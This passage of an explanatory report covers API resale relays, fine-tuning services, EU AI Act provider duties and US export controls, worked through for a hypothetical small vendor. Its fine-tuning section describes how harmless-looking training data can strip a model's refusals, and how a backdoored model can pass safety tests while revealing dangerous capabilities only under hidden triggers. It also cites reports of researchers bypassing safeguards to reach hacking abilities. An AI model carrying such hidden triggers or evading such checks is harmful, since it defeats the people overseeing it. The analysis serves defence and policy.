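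A simple calculation shows how screening could matter even at these prices. Suppose a $200 monthly subscription allows as much use as $2,000 would buy through the API, spread evenly over 30 days. A relay that resells all of it at 15% of the API price takes in $300 a month, or $10 a day. Suppose also that getting past an ID check costs $30. Qian mentions that black-market sellers once charged slightly less than that for iris scans used to pass another company's check, but the other figures are invented.

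| How the relay gets the account | Cost without an ID check | Days to break even | Cost with an ID check | Days to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for the subscription | $200 | 20 | $230 | 23 |
| Uses a stolen card | $0 | 0 | $30 | 3 |

The ID check makes little difference to a relay that pays for its subscriptions, but a relay using stolen cards is no longer profitable from the first request. Detection speed matters more. If the developer closes every account after ten days, the paying relay loses at least $100 on each one, while the relay using stolen cards still makes $70 after the ID check. To stop the second relay, the developer would have to catch the account within three days or reject the card at the start.

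Low prices therefore show that screening currently costs resellers less than they save through fraud and subsidised plans, not that screening is ineffective. A developer can target those savings directly, and Anthropic says it has tightened verification for the education, security-research and start-up accounts that fraudsters most often exploited. A better test of screening would be whether relay prices rise after a developer introduces a new check.

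Some customers already pay a premium. One relay in the CISPA audit charged about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and another charged 9% above the official price for GPT-4o mini. Regional restrictions may have raised the price for those customers, although some may not have known the official rate.

The reply is least convincing when applied to someone who needs only a few dangerous answers. Qian points out that a terrorist could use the same route as a programmer avoiding a regional ban. Doubling the price of tokens might ruin a distillation project that needs millions of responses, but it would not deter a person who needs 50. So few requests would not stand out in a relay's traffic either, so the vendor has to recognise the individual requests as dangerous.

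### How an honest vendor can spot a reseller

Marlpit's contract forbids customers to resell its service, and the company has one operations manager to enforce this. In a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) told developers to watch for three warning signs: new accounts that immediately reach maximum use, subscriptions with disproportionate use, and volumes that would suit a large company.

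The table adds signs from Anthropic's investigation and a few that follow from how relays work. All of them can have innocent explanations.

| Sign | Why a reseller might show it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A new account reaches its limit on the first day | It already has paying users | The customer has moved from another vendor |
| Requests cover unrelated subjects, languages and apps | Strangers share the account | The customer runs a general-purpose chatbot |
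| Several accounts share a card and are busy at the same times | One operator has spread its traffic between them | They belong to departments of one company |
| Much of the traffic moves to a new model within a day of its launch | Users ask for the newest model by name | The customer updates its product quickly |
| Use doesn't fit the stated purpose | The purpose was a cover story | The customer has launched another product |
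| The customer's website sells tokens or API keys | It is reselling access | The developer has approved the arrangement |

The website is the best place to start because relays have to advertise to find users. Marlpit could search for each large customer's name and web address in a few minutes, without reading any prompts. Finding nothing wouldn't rule out resale, since a relay could sell under another name.

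If Marlpit suspects a particular relay, it could buy a few dollars' worth of access and send a harmless prompt containing a unique phrase, similar to how Dragos used planted credentials. Marlpit could search for the phrase in memory without storing other customers' prompts. If the phrase arrived from customer 217, Marlpit would know that requests from the relay were passing through that account. It would still have to ask the customer whether they were reselling access or someone had stolen their key.

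Marlpit also has to avoid supplying relays by accident. Willison wants developers to offer strict spending caps on API keys, so that an app stops working when it reaches its limit. Marlpit could set such a cap for each customer, which would limit the loss from a stolen key. If the pharmacy chatbot will write software for anyone who visits the website, a relay can use it as a free coding model and sell access to it, and the chatbot firm will get the bill. Limiting each visitor's requests and refusing those unrelated to pharmacies would make the chatbot much less attractive to relays.

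Marlpit's shared key also makes its own traffic look like a relay's. MITRE's *AI Service Proxies* warns that such mixed traffic can hide malicious activity. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, the routes Chinese developers have used include outside aggregators that obscure information about their users. Marlpit's agreement with the developer distinguishes it from a relay, but an automated detector may not take that into account.

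The three agencies recommend that developers subtly alter their replies to suspected distillers, to make the replies less useful for training. If a developer did this to Marlpit by mistake, Marlpit might have no suspension to appeal, and the pharmacy chatbot could start giving worse answers about medicines without anyone at Marlpit knowing why. Marlpit can reduce the risk of a false alarm by attaching a stable identifier for each end user and warning the developer before a large new customer starts sending requests. To check for altered replies, it can regularly ask the model a fixed set of questions and compare the scores with earlier ones, though small changes would be hard to catch this way. When Wu and colleagues simulated a service that secretly sent a quarter of its GPT-6 Astra requests to the related model GPT-6 Luna, their test detected the switch only 4% of the time.

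## Fine-tuning services and the models they release

A customer that has downloaded a fine-tuned model doesn't need a relay, because it can run the model where Marlpit can't see or stop it. Marlpit therefore has to do all its enforcement before the download, when the customer may not have done anything wrong yet.

In Marlpit's other products, the model also provides some protection by refusing many dangerous requests. Recent work, including *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025), warns that fine-tuning can weaken those refusals. A January 2024 policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) called customer fine-tuning "fundamentally at odds with the safety guardrails" of the original model.

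A 2023 study by Qi and others, cited by Williams and colleagues, found that fine-tuning can compromise a model's safety even when the user doesn't intend it. An insurer that fine-tunes a model on its claims categories could end up with one that refuses fewer harmful requests, and would have no particular reason to check.

### Six points of control

A fine-tuning service can intervene when it admits a customer, receives the training data, decides which training methods to offer, tests the finished model, monitors it in use, or releases the weights. The table compares OpenAI's service with Thinking Machines Lab's, called Tinker.

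| | OpenAI | Thinking Machines Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start a training job? | Organisations that have recently used a fine-tuned model; nobody after 6 January 2027 | Customers that accept the terms and confirm they are not under sanctions |
| Does it screen training data? | Yes, and it can reject a file | It may, but accepts no duty to do so |
| What can customers train? | A few of OpenAI's own models | Other developers' models, the customer's own and the company's own |
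| Does it test the finished model? | Yes, in 13 safety categories | The terms require no safety test |
| Does it monitor use? | Yes | It may, but accepts no duty to do so |
| Can customers download the result? | No; they use it through the API | Yes, for certain open models |

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company stopped accepting organisations new to fine-tuning on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July it shut out those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The notice gives no reason, so the closure isn't evidence that the safeguards failed. According to *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (2026), Microsoft extended training on two older OpenAI models for its current customers in February. A firm that has never fine-tuned a model now has fewer closed models to choose from. If it fine-tunes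 an open-weight model instead, it may be able to download the result.

To open an account with Thinking Machines Lab, a customer must confirm that it isn't on a sanctions list, isn't at least 50% owned or otherwise controlled by anyone who is, and isn't in an embargoed country. Marlpit could check the answers, because perhaps ten of its 400 customers will want fine-tuning, and the operations manager could trace the owners of that many companies.

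Training data is easier to check than live requests because it arrives as a file and nobody is waiting for a reply. The file may also be short. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with 50, which a vendor's operations manager could read in half an hour. A file of 50,000 examples would need a classifier. Microsoft's 2025 documentation describes such a check. If the classifier finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails, and the customer gets a list of the harm types and isn't charged.

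A vendor that limits the training methods it offers has fewer things to inspect. In supervised fine-tuning, the customer supplies examples of good replies, so the vendor mainly has to check those examples. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies a grader that scores each reply, and training steers the model towards higher scores. The vendor has to check the grader as well as the prompts. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists only one model for this method, o4-mini, which OpenAI scheduled for shutdown on 23 October 2026.

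A vendor can also add safety examples to the training data or remove problematic ones. It should keep track of earlier jobs too, because customers may be able to fine-tune a model they have already fine-tuned, as OpenAI allows. Marlpit would do better to compare each new version with the original model than with the previous version, since several small changes can add up to a large one.

OpenAI tests every finished model before the customer can deploy it. The tests cover 13 categories, including hate, instructions for self-harm, sexual content involving minors and advice on committing crimes. None specifically covers malware or biological weapons, although the category for illicit advice may include both. If too many replies in one category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category caused the block. Like a warning, this feedback can help a deliberate abuser, so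 Marlpit could give such feedback once and have a person review any second attempt.

While the vendor hosts a fine-tuned model, it can monitor requests as it would for any other model, and it can switch the model off. OpenAI planned to remove customers' fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on 23 October 2026 simply because the underlying models were old.

Thinking Machines Lab gives up that power when it lets a customer download an open model, but it keeps the weights of its own models unless it agrees otherwise in writing. The customer may use a downloaded model for lawful purposes and must still follow the original developer's terms. When the contract ends, the customer normally has 30 days to retrieve its weights, but not if Thinking Machines Lab ended the contract because the customer broke the rules. The threat of losing the weights is therefore useful only against a customer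 that has no copy outside the company's servers.

Refusing to let a customer download a fine-tuned model protects less when the original weights are public, because the customer could download the same open-weight model from Hugging Face, rent chips and repeat the training. The refusal mainly stops customers who lack the skill or money to do that. Withholding the weights is a much stronger control with a closed model, because the customer can't get the original weights to train.

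Together AI and Fireworks AI also sell training on open-weight models. Together's general rules ban medical and financial information, which would probably exclude the insurer's claims files unless the insurer removed most of their useful content. Fireworks, through which Cursor obtained Kimi, did not log prompts to open-weight models by default in 2025. If the same default applies to a customer's fine-tuned version, Fireworks would have little text to examine after a complaint, even though it still ran the model.

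### What data screening and safety tests miss

*Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* describes two ways for a malicious customer to get past a fine-tuning service's checks. The training data can look completely harmless, so a filter for harmful examples doesn't flag it. The finished model can also behave well in tests and show dangerous capabilities only under conditions that the customer knows.

A simple calculation shows why a longer test may not solve the second problem. Suppose the hidden condition occurs by chance in one of every million test prompts. The probability that a test of 10,000 prompts includes it at least once is:

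1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.01, or 1%

Even a test of a million prompts would have only about a 63% chance of including it. The test would then have to detect one bad reply among a million, but OpenAI blocks a model only when too many replies in a category fail. This kind of threshold is suited to detecting a model that has become generally worse, which is probably what the insurer has to worry about.

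Screening and testing catch different customers. A data filter should stop someone who uploads a file of openly violent material, but it can't show the insurer that harmless examples have weakened the model. Marlpit could detect this by asking the model the same questions before and after training and comparing the refusals. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* considers auditing the fine-tuning job as a further defence. In an audit, Marlpit might examine the data, the original model and the finished model together, and judge whether the changes make sense for an insurer.

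OpenAI names its 13 categories but doesn't disclose the pass marks, how many models it blocks or how many harmful ones get through, so outsiders can't calculate a detection rate.

Customers' complaints give some idea of the false alarms. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer said OpenAI had rejected a training file as unsafe even though its public moderation tool flagged hardly anything in it. Another customer reported the same experience. Marlpit could use the public tool for a first check, but the results may not predict what a developer will accept.

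In another post, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a new model failed OpenAI's tests, even though the same data and settings had passed before. A reply said OpenAI had rolled out an update to stop this happening again, and advised waiting a day or two before retrying a rejected job. Two complaints can't establish how common such errors are, but they show that a result can depend on when OpenAI runs the test, so a pass from last year may mean little today. If Marlpit changes its own tests, it should rerun them on the fine-tuned models it already hosts, though it can't do this for models its customers have downloaded.

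### Whether developers or modifiers should be responsible

Suppose the insurer's model starts giving advice on making explosives. One company trained the original model, Marlpit ran the fine-tuning and the insurer chose the data. Williams and colleagues ask where the law should place the duty to prevent this kind of harm. They concentrate on the EU and the UK, and assume that governments will regulate the original developers in some way. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

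1. Original developers tend to have the money and expertise to reduce risks, so it makes sense to start with them.
2. A firm that modifies a model can make it more capable or undo its safeguards, so the developer's precautions may not last.
3. The developer can't foresee every modification, and the modifier may know too little about the original model to judge the effects of its own changes.
4. Modifiers range from individuals to large corporations, and their number is growing, so a single set of rules is unlikely to suit them all.

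The paper considers three responses, each with serious drawbacks.

| Response | Attraction | Objections |
|---|---|---|
| Put duties on modifiers, such as testing for new dangerous capabilities and reporting incidents | Reaches the firm that made the change | Covers a huge number of firms; costs small ones disproportionately; some lack the access they would need to comply |
| Put duties on developers, such as limiting what customers can modify | Concentrates on a few well-resourced firms | Developers may forbid too much; some risks remain; a regulator may be unable to step in when a developer's safeguards fail |
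| Add no new duties, but issue guidance and clarify who must pay compensation for harm | Keeps regulation narrow | May not reduce the risk enough |

Williams and colleagues recommend a combined approach in which governments issue voluntary guidance for both developers and modifiers, and any rules for developers cover the risks from later modification. Governments would add direct duties for modifiers only where modifiers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

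This works well for a closed model that customers fine-tune through the developer's API. OpenAI can read the data, choose the method, test the result and refuse to run it, so it is the company best able to carry out such a duty. It works less well for open weights. Once the developer has published them, it can't stop anyone from changing them, and if the original model is capable enough, almost anyone who downloads it can raise the risk. Williams and colleagues hoped to spare small firms and propose using criteria to pick out a subset of modifiers, but unless regulators choose those criteria carefully, the last recommendation could still apply to many of those firms.

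A fine-tuning service doesn't fit neatly into either group. It did not develop the original model, and although it runs the training, its customer decides what the model learns. Regulating these services might still answer part of the objection about numbers, because a single service may train models for thousands of customers, and it handles both the data and the finished model. But as with refusing downloads, a customer that dislikes the checks can avoid them by training an open-weight model on rented chips. A firm with twelve employees would also have to be able to follow any rule for fine-tuning services.

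### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that develops it and offers it under its own name. Under the Act, fine-tuning can produce a new model, but it doesn't specify when the firm that did the fine-tuning becomes a provider.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat anyone who modifies a model as the provider of the modified model only if the change makes a significant difference to its generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). One indication of a significant difference is that the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* repeats this figure and adds that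 most fine-tuning will fall below it.

The insurer's job falls far below it. Training compute is usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters (the values stored in the weights) times the number of training tokens. Suppose Marlpit's open-weight model has 8 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The insurer supplies 1,000 examples of 500 tokens each, and Marlpit trains the model on them three times, for a total of 1.5 million tokens.

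Original training: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

Fine-tuning: 6 × 8 billion × 1.5 million = 7.2 × 10^16 FLOP

| | FLOP | Multiple of the insurer's job |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 7.2 × 10^23 | 10 million |
| One third of the original training | 2.4 × 10^23 | 3.3 million |
| Fallback threshold if the original figure is unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 | 460,000 |

The parameter count appears in both calculations and cancels out, so the result depends on how much text each company used. To reach one third, the insurer would need 5 trillion tokens, or 10 billion examples of this length. Someone following OpenAI's advice to start with 50 examples would be 20 times further away.

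The fallback applies when the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it. The threshold is then a third of 10^23 FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model, as in the table, and a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

Cursor may be one of the few firms to exceed the Commission's threshold, which is a third of the computing power used to train the original model. The company said most of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into its own training. If so, it used more than Moonshot had used on Kimi K2.5. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the threshold, but expects more to do so as companies put more computing power into them.

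A firm that crosses the threshold must document only its own changes to the model, adopt a copyright policy for the data it added and publish a summary of that data. A firm based outside the EU also needs a representative there. The duties are much heavier if the original model carried systemic risk, because the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The firm must then notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

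A company that modifies a model may have these duties even if it only uses the model in-house. The Commission counts a model as being on the EU market if a company uses it internally for something essential to a service it provides to others. For example, an insurer that crossed the threshold could have these duties if it used its model to settle European customers' claims.

It may also be unclear who modified the model. When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, the Commission treats control of the weights as an important factor in deciding whether the original provider or the customer modified it. This suggests that OpenAI is the modifier when a model never leaves its servers. Marlpit's case is harder because the original developer is not involved, Marlpit holds the weights during training, and the insurer takes them afterwards.

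The test's main weakness is that it measures how much training someone did, not what the training changed. OpenAI reports improvements from 50 to 100 examples, so a tiny job can clearly alter a model's behaviour, and a job that weakened its refusals could be just as small. The Commission calls the one-third figure "indicative", and *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) interprets the guidelines as requiring a case-by-case assessment. On that reading, a small but dangerous modification could still make someone a provider. But the FAQ says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute. Neither the guidelines nor the FAQ is legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

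The guidelines also don't state who is responsible for a modification that falls below the threshold. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, infers that responsibility stays with the original provider. For Marlpit's open-weight model, the developer would then be responsible for a version it may never have seen. Orrick suggests an exception if the modified model goes on the market under the modifier's own name or trademark. The insurer could therefore become responsible if it sold its fine-tuned model to other insurers under its own brand, even if it had used only 1,000 examples.

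## What export-control law asks of a small vendor

US export controls restrict sending certain goods, software and technical information to certain places and people. These rules apply fairly well to a file that crosses a border, so if the insurer that fine-tuned a model with Marlpit has an office in Toronto and someone there downloads the finished weights, Marlpit has probably exported something. It is much less clear whether the rules cover a person in Toronto who only sends prompts to a model in Virginia.

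### Exports, deemed exports and sanctions

The Bureau of Industry and Security enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which cover commercial items that may also have military uses. Under these regulations, an export is a shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States. Making software available for download abroad has long counted as an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A reexport moves a controlled item from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer changes who has the item or what they use it for within a single foreign country.

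If Marlpit shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign employee in its US office, the regulations treat this as an export to the employee's home country, known as a deemed export. Permanent residents and refugees don't count as foreign persons under this rule, so a passport alone doesn't show whether the rule applies. For example, it doesn't apply to an engineer with a Brazilian passport and a green card.

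Most exports don't need a licence. Whether one does depends on the item, its destination, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The regulations also exclude most published software and technology, probably including Qwen weights that anyone can download. The insurer's fine-tuned version isn't public, but Marlpit probably wouldn't need a licence to send it to Toronto either, because the government has repealed the only control written specifically for model weights.

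That control was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. Commerce never enforced the rule, announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it, and formally did so in November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the repeal removed entry 4E091, which covered model weights, from the list of controlled items. Marlpit would still need to check that the recipient and the intended use weren't restricted for some other reason.

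Sanctions are a separate body of law, which the Treasury administers. They restrict dealings with particular people, companies and countries, and they cover services as well as goods. Marlpit therefore can't sell translations to a company whose assets the Treasury has blocked, even if no controlled item leaves the United States and regardless of whether API access counts as an export.

The Commerce Department's Entity List, by contrast, restricts the supply of items. Marlpit could probably lawfully sell a hosted model's replies to a listed company that isn't under sanctions, if those replies aren't controlled items, though the developer's terms might still forbid the sale. The export regulations also restrict some activities by Americans, such as knowingly providing services that support foreign chemical weapons programmes or Chinese military intelligence. Those restrictions can apply even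 when the service involves no controlled item.

### What a seller is supposed to know

Many export rules apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of something, such as a buyer's plan to pass chips on to a weapons laboratory. The legal meaning is broader than the everyday one because it includes awareness that something is highly probable. Commerce can infer that awareness if a seller consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids them. A seller that strongly suspects the truth and decides not to ask may therefore have knowledge.

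Commerce Department guidance generally lets a seller accept what a customer says unless there is a red flag, a sign of possible diversion that the seller must resolve before going ahead with the sale. Traditional examples include a customer who won't say what a product is for, one who orders a product that doesn't suit its business, and one who offers cash for something people usually buy on credit. A December 2024 rule on advanced chips added eight more red flags, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

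To resolve a red flag, the seller has to find an adequate explanation, and a box ticked by the customer may not be enough. For example, if the Irish firm's Singapore shareholder refused to name its own owner, Marlpit would need documents or other reliable evidence. Without them, it would have to apply for a licence or turn down any transaction that depended on the answer.

Under the guidance, sellers also should not cut off information that would normally reach them. This could cause problems for vendors that promise not to keep prompts, although a privacy policy adopted for ordinary commercial reasons and applied to every customer doesn't look like deliberate avoidance. Deleting the ownership question from a sign-up form because too many applicants gave awkward answers looks much more like deliberate avoidance.

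A vendor can be liable for a violation it didn't know about. Some licence requirements depend only on the item and its destination, and the Treasury can penalise a company that didn't know its customer was under sanctions.

### The opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014

For years, companies that sold hosted software abroad relied on three advisory opinions from the Bureau of Industry and Security. An advisory opinion is the bureau's answer to a company that asks how the regulations apply to its situation.

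In its January 2009 opinion, the bureau concluded that providing computing capacity over the internet was not subject to the regulations. The customer used a computer that stayed where it was. In its 2011 opinion, the bureau concluded that a cloud company didn't need deemed-export licences for foreign administrators who might see customers' controlled data, because the company was not the exporter of that data. In 2014, the bureau reaffirmed its earlier position and applied similar reasoning to software that customers use remotely.

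According to Wiley Rein, foreign customers could use software on a US server without an export taking place, provided they couldn't download it and didn't receive any code, software licence key or controlled technology.

Most of Marlpit's business seems to meet these conditions. A customer who prompts the closed model gets text back and never receives the weights. An API key lets a customer use an account but doesn't unlock a copy of the software. The fine-tuning service doesn't meet the conditions when a customer downloads a model.

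The condition about controlled technology is harder to apply to AI than to accounting software, which doesn't normally produce such technology. If a foreign customer asks a model for detailed production instructions for a controlled missile component, and the model generates some that aren't already public, the reply itself could be controlled technology. Sending it abroad could be an export even though the model never moved. Nobody at Marlpit would know that the model had produced the instructions.

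### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the Commerce Department about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most advanced models. Such a letter notifies one named company that it needs an export licence for specified items. Commerce can issue one without publishing a draft or inviting comments.

The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting, reexporting or transferring either model, including to any foreign person, wherever they were. This covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. In a statement quoted by Willison, Anthropic said the government didn't explain its specific concern in the letter.

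As background, the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that a US company had told senior officials that researchers had bypassed the models' safeguards. The method reportedly gave the researchers access to unrestricted hacking capabilities, including finding unknown software vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them.

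Commerce cited two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. A section of the export regulations lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military-intelligence agency.

Mayer Brown considers both uses unprecedented. Commerce had previously tried to control model weights, but never a model as such, and it had never treated access through an API as an export. The military-intelligence power concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, but the letter also covered people such as a Canadian programmer in Ohio. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but objects that this doesn't explain a licence requirement for every foreign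 person, regardless of country or purpose.

The Next Web (2026) reported that Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore turned both models off for everyone, including Americans and customers who used them through cloud companies. Its other models stayed available.

Marlpit would have had an even harder time, because it doesn't know who the pharmacy chatbot's 30,000 users are. Suppose 5% of those users are foreign persons, and the chatbot firm somehow introduces a nationality check that is right 99% of the time:

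Foreign persons wrongly allowed: 1,500 × 0.01 = 15

Others wrongly refused: 28,500 × 0.01 = 285

These figures are invented, and the check is probably better than any a pharmacy chatbot could run. But the licence requirement would still cover each of the 15 users, so shutting everyone out was the only safe option at short notice.

The letter named Anthropic, so it didn't directly require resellers to get a licence. A reseller still couldn't have ignored it, because the regulations also forbid anyone to sell or service an item knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. In practice, resellers of closed models didn't have to decide whether to comply, because the models had stopped responding.

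On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved access for a group of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter gave no exemption for Fable 5, on which at least one small company had built its product. Commerce withdrew the directive on 30 June, 18 days after sending it.

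The exemptions relied on a short list of approved organisations, which is much easier to administer than a nationality check. An organisation can control who uses its account, and the government can decide whether to trust it. But a small vendor that serves an unknown public would be among the least likely customers to make such a list.

### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech makes litigation software and has employees in Canada. On 23 June, it sued the US government in federal court in Washington, asking a judge to vacate the directive. The Next Web reported that Legion also planned to seek an injunction against enforcement.

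Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion also argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws. The case could therefore test whether Commerce can control API access without new legislation.

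No court appears to have published a ruling on that question. A week after Legion filed its complaint, the government withdrew the order that Legion wanted the judge to vacate. Courts often decline to rule on an order that no longer exists, although a plaintiff can argue that the government might issue another. The withdrawal is not evidence that Legion was right about the law, because the government may have had other reasons for it.

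Legion was in much the same position as the pharmacy chatbot firm. It hadn't broken Anthropic's rules, and screening它 thoroughly would not have helped, because the directive would have excluded its Canadian staff anyway. Appealing to Anthropic would not have helped either, since Anthropic hadn't made the decision. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed ways to assess users' nationality. For a company with twelve employees, a second model that could take over at short notice would probably be a better use of the money.

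### The November 2026 rule on data centres

Commerce's next major step was to restrict Chinese companies' rental of advanced chips abroad. These companies needed a licence to buy Nvidia's best chips, but they could rent the same chips in, say, Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security made the change in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, an interim final rule in force since 19 November 2026. An interim final rule takes effect before the public has commented on it, and comments on this one are due by 19 January 2027.

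The rule requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer covered chips and servers if the supplier knows that three things are true of the data centre receiving them:

1. It will provide direct or indirect access to computing power.
2. The access will be "to or for" a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in a listed country. The list consists of Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China.
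3. The amount will exceed 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of how much calculation a chip can do.

Under this rule, the export is the delivery of the chip, and remote use is still not an export. Whether the delivery needs a licence depends on who will use the chip afterwards. Wiley Rein therefore concludes that the rule considerably narrows the advisory opinions without fully overturning them.

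A data centre can also need a licence after its chips have arrived. If it starts providing large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, the change of use can count as an in-country transfer, even if the current owner had no part in the original sale. Morrison Foerster adds that a foreign manufacturer can't avoid the rule by building US chips into a larger product, because the usual exemption for small amounts of US content doesn't apply.

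The rule applies to data centres "wherever located", but it probably doesn't cover chips that never leave the United States. Putting an American chip into an American data centre isn't an export, nor is it an in-country transfer, since that term covers only transfers within a foreign country. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

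Data centres and chip exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" on customers, including their direct and indirect owners, so the checks would cover the Irish firm's parent in Shanghai. An earlier Commerce rule, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, set conditions for chip exports to China. One was that the recipient use "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access.

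Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, are exempt from the data-centre licence requirement because Commerce considers them less of a threat to national security. The exemption could matter a great deal to a Chinese shopping site, but it wouldn't help a Chinese company that wanted to run a chatbot.

Data centres that were already providing more than the threshold amount to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster also describes a conditional 30-day exemption for shipments already in transit. It calls some of the government's claims about the legality of earlier data-centre arrangements "contestable", so operators may disagree with Commerce about whether they already needed a licence before November.

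A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them. Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. According to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), these reports must be monthly.

### How many chips make 12,000,000

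A chip's TPP is roughly the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, in its fastest standard version, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 = 15,824

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758.3

A data centre crosses the threshold with its 759th H100. That is about 95 servers, since each usually holds eight of these chips. A data centre with newer chips crosses it with fewer of them.

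| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 759 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |

A customer renting 759 H100s around the clock would pay about $1.1 million a month, at an assumed $2 per chip per hour. Few vendors could overlook a customer of that size. The harder cases involve several smaller customers or several sites.

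Linked data centres count together if they share resources and work as a unified whole. Suppose an operator rents 300 H100s to Chinese companies at each of three such sites. Each site provides about 4.7 million units, well below the threshold, but together they provide 14.2 million. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the capacity that serves companies from listed countries from the rest.

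If Marlpit rents 16 H100s for its open-weight model, they total about 253,000 units, or 2% of the threshold. Marlpit's own capacity would not trigger the licence requirement even if all its hosted-model customers were Chinese.

But Marlpit rents its chips from a larger company. If that company's data centre is abroad and already rents 750 H100s to Chinese firms, Marlpit's 16 could take it over the threshold, provided access through Marlpit counts as indirect access. The data-centre operator would then have good reason to ask Marlpit who its customers are and who owns them.

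Suppliers may also impose conditions stricter than the law. Nvidia had said it wouldn't sell to companies that rented more than half of their chips to Chinese firms. After the rule took effect, some sellers of Nvidia chips reportedly refused to supply neoclouds (firms that specialise in renting out AI computing power) that would rent any of the computing power to Chinese firms. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, attributes this to a CNBC report based on two people familiar with the matter.

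If Marlpit's supplier had accepted such a condition and passed it on, the Irish firm could be a problem even if it used a hundredth of one chip. The operations manager would then have to check every customer of the hosted model for Chinese owners. The rule could affect Marlpit's customer screening far more through a supplier's contract than through the rule's own threshold. The rule may also save Marlpit some money, since Stan reports that rental prices for Nvidia's B300 chips fell about 7% in a month as data centres looked for new customers.

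### Selling replies instead of renting chips

Marlpit sells its customers a model's replies and doesn't rent them chips. Whether the November rule covers this depends largely on what "direct or indirect access" to computing power means.

The rule's wording is broad enough to include hosted models. It covers computing power supplied "for" a company as well as to it, and Marlpit's chips do calculations for a customer each time they answer a prompt. The government also says it wants to prevent the use of computing power for "training or running" advanced models. If the rule excluded hosted models, a Chinese company that couldn't rent 800 H100s to run a model could ask a host to run it on the same chips and send back the replies.

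The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) refers to "remote computing arrangements", which suggests renting machines more than buying a model's output. The rule's stated concern is access to chips, and customers of a shared service don't control any. The exception for recommender systems doesn't settle whether the rule also covers buying output, because a Chinese shopping site might run its recommender on rented chips.

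The more a service resembles dedicated capacity, the stronger the case for counting it as a supply of computing power. A host that sets aside 800 H100s for one Chinese customer has supplied that much computing power under almost any reading of the rules, even if the customer has only API access. A host that sells the same customer a few million tokens from a shared pool probably hasn't supplied that much.

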